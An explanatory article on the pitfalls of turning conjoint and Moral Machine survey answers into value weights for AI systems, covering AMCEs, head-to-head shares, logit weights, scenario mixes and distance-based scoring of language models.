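# Pitfalls of using conjoint surveys to set the value tradeoffs of AI systems

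## How answers to paired scenarios become weights

In a conjoint survey, respondents choose between options that differ on several attributes, with each attribute's value set at random. Marketing researchers have used the method since the early 1970s to forecast demand and develop products, and sociologists developed a similar method, the vignette study, in the same decade. Conjoint surveys spread through political science after *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) recast them as randomised experiments. Researchers now also apply them to technology. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) lists surveys on smart-home privacy, care robots for older adults and monitoring at work.

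Designers of AI systems want weights from conjoint surveys because a system that must trade one value off against another needs a rule, and people find it hard to state their own rule in numbers. Weights estimated from people's choices give designers a short formula that also covers cases the survey didn't include, and let designers say that the tradeoff came from the public.

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,789 US adults chose between pairs of values for AI systems, drawn from a set of five that included safety and honesty. Each person's answers became a weight vector, a list of numbers with one entry per value. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) goes further towards a working system. It turns community members' answers into a single weight vector for allocating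 donor hearts, in which life years gained per donor has a weight of 0.37.

### One appointment, two patients

Suppose a clinic has one appointment left this week, and an AI system must decide which of two patients gets it. The designer describes each patient by three attributes, each with two levels. Attribute A is 1 for the younger age level and 0 for the older. Attribute B is 1 if the patient is more likely to benefit from the appointment and 0 if less likely. Attribute C is 1 if the patient has waited longer and 0 if they have waited less.

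A profile describes one patient by one level of each attribute. The profile [101], written in the order A, B, C, describes a younger patient who is less likely to benefit and has waited longer. There are eight possible profiles. Each survey question, or task, shows two profiles side by side. A separate coin flip sets each attribute of each patient, so the two patients may match on some or all of the attributes. The question is a forced choice, meaning the respondent must pick one patient and cannot answer "equal" or "cannot decide".

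Real surveys are much larger than this. In one experiment by Hainmueller and colleagues on US presidential candidates, eight attributes produced 186,624 possible profiles, but 311 respondents judged only 1,733 pairs. Because most profiles never appeared, analysts can't estimate the appeal of each complete profile, so they summarise the answers one attribute at a time.

### The average marginal component effect

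The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average change in the chance that respondents choose a profile when one attribute switches level, averaged over respondents, over the other attributes and over the opposing profile. For age in the appointment survey, let Yᵢ(x, x′) equal 1 if respondent i would pick patient x over patient x′, and 0 otherwise. Then

AMCE of A = E[ Yᵢ([1BC], [A′B′C′]) − Yᵢ([0BC], [A′B′C′]) ]

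where E stands for the average over respondents and over random draws of B, C, A′, B′ and C′.

Hainmueller and colleagues explain the formula as a hypothetical calculation that applies directly here. We first find the chance that respondents pick a younger patient over a given rival. We then make that patient older, change nothing else, and find the chance again. The difference is the effect of age in that one match-up. We repeat this for every combination of the remaining attributes, including the rival's, and average the differences, weighting each by the probability of its combination.

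A respondent who looks first at benefit, then at waiting time, and uses age only to break ties ranks the eight profiles from [111] at the top to [000] at the bottom. Switching a patient from older to younger moves the profile up one place, so it beats one more of the eight equally likely rivals, and the AMCE of age is 1/8, or 0.125. A longer wait moves the profile up two places, for an AMCE of 0.25, and a better chance of benefit moves it up four, for an AMCE of 0.5. The AMCE for a whole sample is the mean of these individual values across respondents.

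The rival's age is also random, so the AMCE of age compares how a younger and an older patient would each fare against the same mix of rivals, half of whom are young.

### Why a difference in means is enough

Nobody ever observes the same respondent facing the same task with only the patient's age changed. Randomisation gets round this. The coin flip for age takes no account of anything else, so the younger and the older patients in the survey have, on average, the same mix of benefit and waiting time, the same rivals and the same respondents judging them. Any gap in how often people choose them must come from age. The estimate is simply

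(share of younger profiles that respondents chose) − (share of older profiles that respondents chose).

Suppose 1,000 respondents answer ten paired tasks each, so they see 20,000 profiles, about 10,000 of them younger patients. If they pick 5,400 of the younger patients and 4,600 of the older ones, the estimate is 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) restate the result that an ordinary regression of choices on attribute levels yields the AMCEs when attribute levels are drawn independently, even if respondents do not simply add up the attributes when choosing.

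A raw comparison isolates the effect of one attribute only if the attributes vary independently. Designers often rule out combinations that make no sense. In a second experiment, on immigrants applying for admission to the United States, Hainmueller and colleagues included no doctors without a college education. A raw comparison of professions would then mix in the effect of education. Researchers can correct for this by comparing professions within each level of education and averaging the results.

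Two further assumptions concern the respondents. The first is that there is no carry-over between tasks, meaning that a person would give the same answer to the same pair whatever came before it. Someone who has just given three appointments to younger patients, and now favors an older patient to balance them, breaks this assumption. The second is that profile order has no effect, so swapping the left and right patients would not change the choice.

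Analysts can partly check both. If the no-carry-over assumption holds, estimates from the first task should resemble those from the last. In the immigration experiment, the penalty for needing an interpreter, compared with speaking fluent English, was between 0.13 and 0.19 in each of the five tasks and 0.16 overall, and a formal test found no significant difference between tasks. A designer who still has doubts can keep only each person's first answer, though this makes the estimates less precise. For order effects, the five-value survey in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* showed every pair twice with the sides reversed, and people on average made the same choice both times in about 79% of pairs.

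Much of the disagreement behind that figure may be plain inconsistency rather than an order effect, since people often contradict themselves even when nothing is reversed. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) replicated eight published studies and found that respondents who met an identical task twice, moments apart, chose the same profile only about 75% of the time. The two figures come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough.

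Inconsistent answers do distort the estimates, however. If each answer is independently swapped with the same probability, 75% agreement implies that about 15% of answers are swapped, and every AMCE shrinks to roughly 0.7 of its true size. A true effect of 0.50 would appear as 0.35. This equal shrinkage leaves the ratios between attributes, which are what a designer wants, unchanged. But if people make more mistakes on some attributes than on others, the ratios change too.

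### The head-to-head share

The head-to-head share is how often respondents choose profiles with one level of an attribute over profiles with a rival level, such as a younger patient over an older one. People often mistake an AMCE of 0.08 for age for a measure of these direct comparisons. Clayton and colleagues formally define the head-to-head share as a "choice-level marginal mean" and prefer to base the whole analysis on it, because one answer about two profiles is one piece of information.

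When an attribute has two levels, each assigned by a fair coin flip, the AMCE equals the head-to-head share minus one half. In the survey of 1,000 respondents above, about half of the 10,000 tasks compare a younger patient with an older one. In another quarter, both patients are younger, so a younger patient always wins. Those tasks account for 2,500 of the younger patients' 5,400 wins, which leaves 2,900 wins in 5,000 mixed pairs, or 58%. The AMCE is therefore 8 percentage points.

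This no longer holds with more levels. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that the AMCE mixes people's preferences with "compositional effects", which come from the mix of rivals each option faces. Suppose the clinic records waiting time as long, medium or short, and long beats short in 60% of head-to-head choices. If long beats medium 90% of the time while short and medium split evenly, the AMCE of long against short is 0.20. If long and short each beat medium 60% of the time, it is 0.07, even though long still beats short 60% of the time.

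The number of levels also limits how large an AMCE can be. In the proofs that accompany the article, Ganter shows that under uniform draws the AMCE for an attribute with k levels cannot exceed 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two levels and 0.9 for ten. Hainmueller and colleagues see it as an advantage that AMCEs put attributes on a common scale, and they are right for effects on the chance of selection. But a designer who reads the same numbers as a measure of how much people care can go wrong, because splitting waiting time into ten bands can raise its apparent importance even if nobody's preferences change. Ganter's review of 61 articles found none with a research question purely about selection, though almost all reported AMCEs or quantities derived from them. Designers of value tradeoffs also mostly want to know what people prefer.

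The head-to-head share is still not the share of people who favour a level when everything else is equal. The respondent who uses age only as a tie-breaker always picks the younger of two otherwise identical patients. Across all mixed pairs, however, this person picks the younger patient in only 10 of 16 cases (62.5%), because benefit or waiting time usually decides the choice before age is considered.

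### Weights in a Bradley-Terry or logit model

The number that most resembles a weight in the everyday sense comes from a model of choice. The Bradley-Terry model gives every option a positive strength and sets the chance that it beats a rival at its own strength divided by the sum of the two. A logit model for a conjoint survey adds that the logarithm of a profile's strength is a weighted sum of its attributes. The chance of choosing [ABC] over [A′B′C′] is then

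1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = wA(A − A′) + wB(B − B′) + wC(C − C′).

Here wA, wB and wC are the weights, and d is the difference between the two patients' weighted scores. If d is zero, each patient is equally likely to be chosen, and as d grows the choice approaches certainty. The model is based on random utility theory, which treats each choice as a comparison of two scores, each with a random disturbance added. Marketing researchers call the contribution of each level its part-worth utility, and Brauner describes these as the implicit weights that people place on features. Louviere, Flynn and Carson argue that surveys based on this theory should be called "discrete choice experiments", including many studies labelled conjoint analysis.

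If the clinic's respondents behave exactly as the model requires, with weights of 0.5 for age, 2 for benefit and 1 for waiting, the quantities discussed so far have the following values.

| Attribute | Logit weight | Chance of winning, all else equal | Head-to-head share | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: younger | 0.5 | 62% | 58% | 0.08 |
| B: more likely to benefit | 2 | 88% | 86% | 0.36 |
| C: waited longer | 1 | 73% | 67% | 0.17 |

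Suppose people come to care far more about benefit, so that its weight rises from 2 to 6, while their view of age stays the same. The logit weight of age remains 0.5, and a younger patient still wins 62% of the time when all else is equal. But the AMCE of age falls from 0.08 to 0.06, because benefit now decides nearly every pair in which it differs. An AMCE therefore reflects how much an attribute matters in competition with the other attributes in the survey, whereas a logit weight is meant not to depend on those other attributes.

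Estimating a behavioural model requires an assumption about how people choose. Hainmueller and colleagues object that the estimates are valid only if that assumption is true, whereas the AMCE is valid whether respondents add up scores, apply a strict order of priorities or do something else. They are right, but this does not make the AMCE a decision rule. A respondent might look at benefit first, then favour the younger of two patients who are both likely to benefit and the older of two who are both unlikely to, and look at waiting time last. Age would decide many of this person's choices, but its AMCE would be zero because the two effects cancel. A system that used the AMCE as the weight for age would therefore ignore something the respondent cares about.

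This is called an interaction, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. In the immigration experiment, for example, being a doctor rather than a janitor raised the chance of selection by 22 percentage points for applicants with no plans to look for work, but by a statistically insignificant 7 points for applicants with a job contract.

A plain weighted sum can still predict well. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* compares a linear model with predictors built on large language models, which also had access to participants' explanations of their choices. None of these predictors did better than the linear model on held-out answers. This is fair support for linear weights in that survey, with its particular objectives, but each new set of attributes needs the same test.

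Published studies also calculate weights in other ways. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026), a study of tradeoffs between fairness and privacy, takes the gap between the best and worst part-worth of each attribute and rescales the gaps to sum to 100%. With this method, the clinic's weights become 14%, 57% and 29%. The five-value survey bases its weights on how often each value wins, counting only pairs in which the person made the same choice in both orders. Anyone who ranks the five values strictly and answers consistently gets weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, no matter how strongly they prefer the top value.

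### From survey to system

Six steps lead from the survey to a working rule, and each admits its own kind of error.

1. Choose attributes. Only what the designer lists can receive a weight, and anything listed will probably receive one. The Moral Machine, a very large online survey of dilemmas for self-driving cars, obtained preferences about social status because status was among its attributes.

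2. Draw scenarios. When attributes interact, the AMCE depends on how often each combination appears. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the political science articles they reviewed drew all levels with equal probability, which yields a "uniform" AMCE; the "population" AMCE uses the frequencies of the cases one cares about.

3. Collect choices. Forced choice turns indifference and refusal into a preference for one patient or the other. Some rules that people hold, such as giving each group a fair share of appointments over a month, concern many decisions together and cannot show up in any single pair.

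4. Estimate. Here the designer decides, often without noticing, whether the result counts people or strength of preference. An AMCE adds up places gained in each person's ranking, as the Borda voting rule does, and so it can favour a level that most respondents reject. What "strength" means is a further question, because a place in a ranking, a logit weight and a strongly felt conviction are different things.

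5. Merge people. An AMCE has already merged them, since it is an average over respondents. With a separate weight vector for each person, the designer must pick an aggregation rule. The heart transplant project took the mean and described it as one of many possible strategies; a voting rule is another, and the choice can change who gets the organ.

6. Deploy. With weights of 0.5, 2 and 1, a younger patient who has waited longer scores 1.5 and an older patient who is more likely to benefit scores 2, so the system gives the appointment to the older patient. It will do so every time this pair comes up. The same model implies that respondents would choose the younger patient in 38% of their answers. Whether a measured tradeoff of this kind should bind the system at all is a moral and political question, and a more precise estimate will not answer it.

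## What the large moral-dilemma surveys asked and measured

The best-known survey of public value tradeoffs for machines is the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decide who should live when a self-driving car's brakes fail. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) summarise 39.61 million of these decisions, from 233 countries, dependencies and territories, as nine average effects. Other researchers now use these effects as a benchmark of human moral preference, especially for language models. Awad and colleagues call them average marginal component effects (AMCEs), but because of how the site paired its characters, each one is a head-to-head difference. It measures how strongly people's choices favour one side of an attribute, not how much of one value they would give up for another.

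### How the site generated its dilemmas

In every dilemma, the car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills the other. Each group has one to five characters from a set of 20, which includes children, elderly people, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors see a drawing of each outcome, can open a written description, and click the outcome they prefer. Nothing is uncertain, since visitors know exactly who is in each group and the group the car hits always dies.

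A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six attributes of the characters, with two dilemmas for each attribute. The software draws characters at random within these rules:

- Species: humans face an equal number of pets.
- Number: a group faces a copy of itself with one to four characters added.
- Age: younger characters face an equal number of older ones of the same gender.
- Fitness: fitter characters face an equal number of less fit ones of the same gender.
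- Gender: female characters face their male counterparts, such as a female athlete against a male athlete.
- Social status: characters of higher status face an equal number of lower status. For the published estimate, Awad and colleagues kept only executives against homeless people.

Three more attributes vary in each dilemma: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Together these rules allow about 26 million different dilemmas. The thirteenth dilemma is completely random and can put any characters, in any numbers, on either side.

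In an age dilemma, both groups were the same size, and in a number dilemma, the larger group contained a copy of the smaller one. Only the random dilemma could make visitors choose between one child and two elderly people, so they rarely faced that choice. The background attributes sometimes conflicted with the characters' attributes, for example when younger pedestrians crossed on red and older ones on green. The site also had no button for treating everyone equally, and *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argues that the apparent preference for unequal treatment comes from dilemmas that lack this option.

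### Who took part

The data cover June 2016 to December 2017 and come from about 2.3 million people. The site went viral and drew them without recruitment. Visitors could play as many sessions as they liked and, at the end of each one, share a summary of their decisions with friends. About 586,000 gave usable demographic details, and only 27% of these were women. Most users had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

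To see how much this matters, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. This is somewhat reassuring, but the method assumes, for example, that older women who visited the site resemble older women who did not. The worldwide results also give more weight to countries with many visitors, such as the United States, Russia and Germany. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

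Every conjoint survey assumes that responses don't depend on a dilemma's position in the session or on the side of the screen where an outcome appears. Both assumptions were tested, and the estimates barely changed with either factor. The estimates were larger among visitors who opened the written description, so some of those who didn't open it may have misread the drawings.

### What the nine effects measure

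For each attribute, Awad and colleagues take the probability that visitors spare characters with one level and subtract the probability for the other level. In the appointment survey, separate coin flips set each patient's attributes, so half of all pairs match on any given attribute. In the Moral Machine, by contrast, the article's supplement reports that women always faced men, humans always faced pets, and exactly one of the two outcomes required the car to swerve. Matching pairs did occur for two background attributes, but the analysts excluded them from those estimates, comparing pedestrians only with passengers and legal crossers only with illegal ones.

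All nine effects therefore come from direct contests between rival levels. Since a visitor spares exactly one of the two groups, each effect follows from the head-to-head share, h:

effect = h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1.

The published effect of 0.49 for age means that visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. In the appointment survey, the AMCE is the head-to-head share minus one half, and applying that rule here would wrongly give 99%.

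The table converts all nine effects this way. The values for age and for staying on course come from Awad and colleagues. The other seven come from *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), which rounds them slightly differently from passage to passage.

| Preference | Effect | Head-to-head share |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | about 0.6 | 80% |
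| More characters over fewer | about 0.6 | 80% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Legal over illegal crossers | about 0.4 | 70% |
| Higher over lower status | about 0.3 | 65% |
| Fitter over less fit | about 0.2 | 60% |
| Women over men | about 0.1 | 55% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | about 0.1 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The two designs are special cases of one formula. If a two-level attribute matches in a share s of all pairs, then

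effect = (1 − s)(2h − 1).

In the Moral Machine, s is 0, and with fair coin flips it is 1/2. So a head-to-head share of 60% gives an effect of 0.20 in the first design and 0.10 in the second, even though people's opinions are the same.

Awad and colleagues had recently added a small proportion of dilemmas between similar groups, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They expected that including them in equal numbers would have halved five of the six character effects. The effects of legality, of being a pedestrian and of staying on course would have grown, because these factors decide more choices when the characters are alike.

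Some of the labels also cover several comparisons. The preference for "the young" over "the elderly" pools comparisons of children with adults, adults with elderly people, and children with elderly people. The effect of number is an average over cases with one to four additional lives.

The random dilemmas show that an effect can depend heavily on the rest of the scene. Awad and colleagues used the dilemmas with only one character on one side to estimate how that character's identity changes the chance of being spared. Replacing an adult with a cat lowers that chance by only 0.16, although it is about 0.6 higher for humans than for pets when the two are compared directly. This is likely because a lone character often faces a larger group, and respondents then choose by group size regardless of who the character is. A designer could use either figure as "the effect of species" and build very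 different systems.

### Why the effects are not weights

Awad and colleagues introduce the nine effects as the "relative importance" of nine preferences, and their supplement describes the effects as meaningfully comparable. They are comparable as measures of how lopsided visitors' choices were. Visitors agreed more about sparing the young (0.49) than about sparing women (0.1), but it is a mistake to treat these figures as the amounts that youth and gender should add to a person's score.

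Suppose the clinic copies the Moral Machine's pairing rule. It asks 100 respondents one question about patients who differ only in waiting time and another about patients who differ only in their chance of benefit. On the first question, 95 choose the patient who has waited longer, which gives an effect of 0.90. On the second, 70 choose the patient more likely to benefit, which gives an effect of 0.40. The remaining 30 choose the other patient because they think that person is worse off.

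Suppose too that all 100 respondents care far more about the question on benefit than the one on waiting time, and use waiting time only to break ties. A system with weights of 0.90 for waiting and 0.40 for benefit will give the appointment to a patient who has waited longer over one who is more likely to benefit. Seventy of the 100 would have chosen the second patient. The clinic cannot discover this from its survey, because it never asked them to weigh waiting time against benefit.

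If everyone prefers a longer wait when benefit is equal, and a better chance of benefit when waiting time is equal, both effects are 1. They are 1 whether people would trade a week of waiting for a large improvement in benefit, a small one, or none at all.

The effects would resemble weights if everybody held the same weights and gave different answers only because of random error. The logit model would then turn each head-to-head share h into a weight, ln(h / (1 − h)). Age would get about 1.07 and staying on course about 0.12, a ratio of roughly nine to one, close to the ratio between the published effects. But under this assumption, every minority answer is a mistake. A 55% share for women over men could mean that nearly everyone is close to indifferent, or that two large camps firmly disagree, and only the first reading justifies a small weight.

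The raw answers contain more information than the nine effects, since they include the random dilemmas and the conflicts between character and background attributes. Other researchers have used the answers to fit models of individual visitors' weights and then averaged those weights.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine effects separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They standardised the effects across countries and grouped similar countries with a clustering algorithm, which produced three clusters:

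- Western: North America and many European countries.
- Eastern: countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- Southern: Latin America, together with France and some places with historical ties to it.

The preferences for younger and for higher-status characters are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also show a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and for fit characters. The clusters hardly differ in their preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally over those crossing illegally.

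Data from the World Values Survey give these patterns some outside support. The more a country differs culturally from the United States in that survey, the more its Moral Machine answers tend to differ from American ones (correlation 0.49). Random clicking could not easily explain this correlation, but the comparison does not correct for who visited the site in each country.

Awad and colleagues describe the clusters as differing in the weight they give to some preferences, but a difference in average effect can have other explanations. Suppose people in one country spare the younger group in 75% of contests and people in another do so in 60%. The effect is 0.50 in the first country and 0.20 in the second. Everyone in the second country might care less about age, or a larger minority might care just as much but want to protect the old. A designer who lowers the weight on youth for that country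 has assumed the first explanation.

### Three fixed dilemmas in 42 countries

The Moral Machine site also offered three versions of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about killing one person to save five. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, collected between June 2017 and March 2019. The analysis included only people who had answered all three versions, and only countries with at least 200 such people.

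In the first version, Switch, a man can divert a runaway railway car onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the one person's body stops the car. In Footbridge, the man must push a large person into the car's path. On average across countries, 81% of participants accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

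Every participant in this study saw the same three dilemmas, so it was not a conjoint survey, and each result is the share of people who would act. Support falls by 30 percentage points when the method changes from a switch to a push, even though the choice is still five lives against one. The value people place on saving more lives therefore depends on how the one person dies. The nine effects cannot show this interaction, and a system with a single fixed weight for lives saved would not account for it.

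Support for sacrifice followed the same order across the Switch, Loop and Footbridge dilemmas in each country, but the levels differed. Countries varied more in their support for sacrifice in Footbridge than in the gap between Switch and Loop. Awad and colleagues found more support for sacrifice in countries where people can easily form new relationships. They suggest that people who depend on lifelong ties have more to lose by holding a view that makes others trust them less. As in the original experiment, men and young people were overrepresented. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men and 75% were younger than 32.

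### Scoring language models by their distance from people

Because the Moral Machine's rules for generating dilemmas are public, researchers can put the same kinds of dilemma to a language model. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, generated 50,000 dilemmas, described them in words and asked four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". Takemoto calculated nine effects for each model and then its Euclidean distance from people:

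D = √[(m₁ − p₁)² + (m₂ − p₂)² + … + (m₉ − p₉)²]

where m₁ to m₉ are the model's effects and p₁ to p₉ are the human ones. A distance of zero means that all nine effects are identical.

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto applied the measure to 52 models, all now superseded. The distances ranged from 0.6 for one version of GPT-4 to 2.0 for two small models in Google's Gemma 2 family. The latest study of this kind, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), evaluated 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters. Larger models were closer to people, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%. Takemoto interprets this as better alignment with human moral preferences, but acknowledges that nobody has yet validated what a shorter distance means in practice.

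The table compares three imaginary models, using the human effects above. The first flips a coin. The second always spares the group that most people would spare in the twelve character dilemmas, and ignores legality, passengers and whether the car swerves. The third answers at random but in the same proportions as people. The last column shows how often each model would give the same answer as a randomly chosen visitor in the character dilemmas.

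| Imaginary model | Distance from people | Same answer as a random visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 1.1 | 50% |
| Always follows the majority | 1.6 | 69% |
| Copies the human proportions | 0 | 59% |

By this distance measure, the model that agrees with people most often is the furthest from them. Choosing at random would have scored better than that model, and better than Claude 3 Opus, which scored 1.2. The measure penalises consistency, because a consistent model has effects near 1 or −1, while a divided population has effects nearer zero.

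It also treats very different errors alike. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto report that GPT-4's effect for humans over pets was about 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people, and its effect for fit over less fit characters was about −0.1, compared with 0.2 for people. Both gaps are 0.3, but in the first case GPT-4 sided with the human majority more reliably than individual people do, and in the second it sided with the minority.

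Takemoto's 2023 study concluded from such gaps that language models may be more "uncompromising" than people. The effects cannot establish this, because a model that always saves the larger group might give up that preference as soon as another consideration arose, and the number dilemmas would not reveal it. Many of the human effects are small because people disagreed with each other, whereas a model's effect is small when its own answers are inconsistent. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) describes the effect more exactly, as a difference between two probabilities of being spared.

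Takemoto defends the framework by arguing that moral dilemmas have no single correct answer, so a benchmark should preserve the spread of human opinion. This is a good reason to use the distance for simulating a population of respondents, but a weaker one when a system has to decide real cases, because copying the human proportions would mean saving the smaller group in about one case in five.

Part of the improvement with model size may also have little to do with values. When Takemoto prompted PaLM 2, an early Google model, to explain why it had saved less fit characters, its explanation was often that fewer people would die, although both groups had the same number of people. Larger models probably make fewer such mistakes, and that alone could bring their effects closer to the human ones.

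In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) use the human data more carefully. They turned three of the nine attributes into decisions about whom a robot should help first, such as whether to help three wheelchair users or one during a hotel evacuation. Four models made 57,600 decisions in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Ng and Kasneci compared these with country scores from the Moral Machine's website, which rescales each effect so that the lowest of 117 countries gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

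On sparing more lives, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68. Japanese visitors still favoured the larger group overall, so the zero does not mean they were indifferent. Ng and Kasneci point out that these scores and a model's choice frequencies are in different units, so the two researchers test only whether a model puts the countries in the same order as the human data. The models mostly did not, and they did worse in Chinese and Japanese than in the Western languages. In many conditions a model chose the larger group almost every time, so differences between countries could not appear. Comparing ranks avoids the false precision of a distance, but it still ranks countries by how lopsided their choices were.

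### A survey in which the attributes compete

In an ordinary conjoint survey, many attributes vary at once, so respondents have to weigh them against each other. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) ran one for *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, in which 1,163 US participants compared pairs of imagined AIs and chose the one it would be more morally wrong to harm.

The AIs varied on 11 features, including autonomy, intelligence, language ability, cooperation with humans and type of body. Most features had three levels: "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent". To keep the task manageable, each participant saw only seven features, which were chosen at random and stayed the same throughout. Every feature made people more reluctant to harm an AI. The largest effects came from a human-like body and from four features that Ladak and colleagues group as prosocial: expressing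 emotions, recognising emotions, cooperating, and acting on moral judgments.

A typical pair might include a cooperative AI with no body and an uncooperative one with a human-like body. A feature can have a large effect here only if it often determines the choice when other features favor the other AI. Ladak and colleagues therefore have better grounds than the Moral Machine's analysts for describing their results as relative importance, at least for these features and levels.

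Intelligence had only two levels, "somewhat" and "to a great extent", while cooperation ranged from "not at all" to "to a great extent". If intelligence has a smaller effect than cooperation, its narrower range may be part of the reason.

The size of an effect also depends on how often the two options differ on a feature. Ladak and colleagues drew each pair of levels from a shuffled list that contained every level twice, so the two AIs matched on a three-level feature in 20% of pairs and on intelligence in a third. If respondents chose the more intelligent AI in 60% of the pairs that differed in intelligence, the formula above would give an effect of about 0.13. The same 60% would give 0.20 under the Moral Machine's rules and 0.10 if an independent coin flip set each AI's intelligence.

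## Which scenarios are shown, and how often

An AMCE is an average over scenarios, so researchers have to decide which scenarios to include and how much each one counts. Most give every combination of attributes the same chance of appearing. If an attribute's effect varies between kinds of cases, this choice can change the size and even the sign of its weight.

### The uniform and the population AMCE

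The uniform AMCE weights every combination of the other attributes equally, while the population AMCE weights them by their frequency in the target distribution, the mix of scenarios to which the result is meant to apply. "Population" here refers to the scenarios, and the respondents are the same in both cases. De la Cuesta and colleagues allow the target distribution to describe real or hypothetical cases.

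Suppose the designers of an AI assistant want a weight for privacy. Each survey question describes a user's request and two possible answers, and each answer either protects or reveals another person's details. Half of the requests are low-stakes, such as choosing a gift for a colleague. In the other half, somebody's health or safety is at risk. Protecting privacy raises the chance that respondents choose an answer by 20 percentage points when the stakes are low, and lowers it by 40 points when they are high. The uniform AMCE is

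0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−40) = −10.

But if 95% of the requests that reach the assistant are low-stakes, the population AMCE is

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (−40) = +17.

The survey suggests that people want the assistant to reveal personal details, but in most of its work they want it to keep those details private. If a fair coin flip decides whether each answer protects or reveals the details, these effects mean that respondents choose a protective answer over a revealing one 70% of the time at low stakes and 10% of the time at high stakes. An assistant that always reveals would therefore match a respondent's choice in 33% of the cases it handles, and one that always protects would match it in 67%. An assistant that protects at low stakes and reveals at high stakes would match it in 71%.

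De la Cuesta and colleagues give a general formula for the gap. Let c be a combination of the other attributes, including those of the opposing profile, and let e(c) be the effect of the attribute in that combination. Then

population AMCE − uniform AMCE = Σ [e(c) − e(c₀)] × [P*(c) − Pᵤ(c)]

where the sum runs over all combinations, P* is the target distribution, Pᵤ is the uniform one, and c₀ is any fixed combination used for reference. The first bracket measures interaction, and the second measures how far the survey's frequencies are from the target's. With high stakes as the reference, the privacy example has only one non-zero term, (20 + 40) × (0.95 − 0.50) = 27 points, which is exactly the gap between −10 and +17.

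The gap disappears if either bracket is zero throughout, or if the survey's mix of scenarios is wrong only in ways that don't affect how much people value the attribute of interest. For example, a survey with too many weekend requests would still give the right weight for privacy if people valued privacy equally on all days.

The stakes are part of the request, so they are the same for both answers. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) calls circumstances that may influence responses "context variables", and warns that researchers easily misread how an attribute's effects vary across contexts. It also notes that conjoint surveys may lack the statistical power to detect this variation. If requests are split evenly between high and low stakes, a survey needs four times as many answers to estimate the difference between the two privacy effects as precisely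 as their average. A survey can therefore be large enough to estimate the average precisely but too small to detect a difference that makes the average misleading.

### A gender effect that depended on the mix of candidates

The best-known demonstration uses a 2019 survey by Ono and Burden on whether voters discriminate against women. Each of 1,583 respondents judged ten pairs of hypothetical candidates for Congress or for president. The candidates varied on 13 attributes, and all levels of each attribute were equally likely to appear. Being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.09 percentage points, which is practically nothing, and a presidential candidate's by 2.42 points. Ono and Burden concluded that discrimination exists mostly in presidential elections.

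Drawing attributes uniformly had produced many unusual politicians in the survey. Two-thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, a position that de la Cuesta and colleagues found for only three of 296 Republican legislators in the 115th Congress. They used data on that Congress to build a target distribution for each party. For congressional candidates, the effect of being a woman was −1.98 points under the Republican distribution and +5.69 points under the Democratic one, where it was about as large as the effect of experience in office.

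Party alone does not explain this, because an equal mix of the Democratic and Republican results would give about +1.9, well above −0.09. When de la Cuesta and colleagues divided the gap between the uniform and Democratic results among the attributes, party accounted for less than 20% of it. Security policy accounted for 1.6 points, and many other attributes added smaller amounts. So even if a designer tests interactions one at a time and finds them all small, the mix of scenarios may still distort the results.

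For presidential choices, the same two distributions were just as far from uniform, but the effect stayed close to −2.42. This is because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes in those choices.

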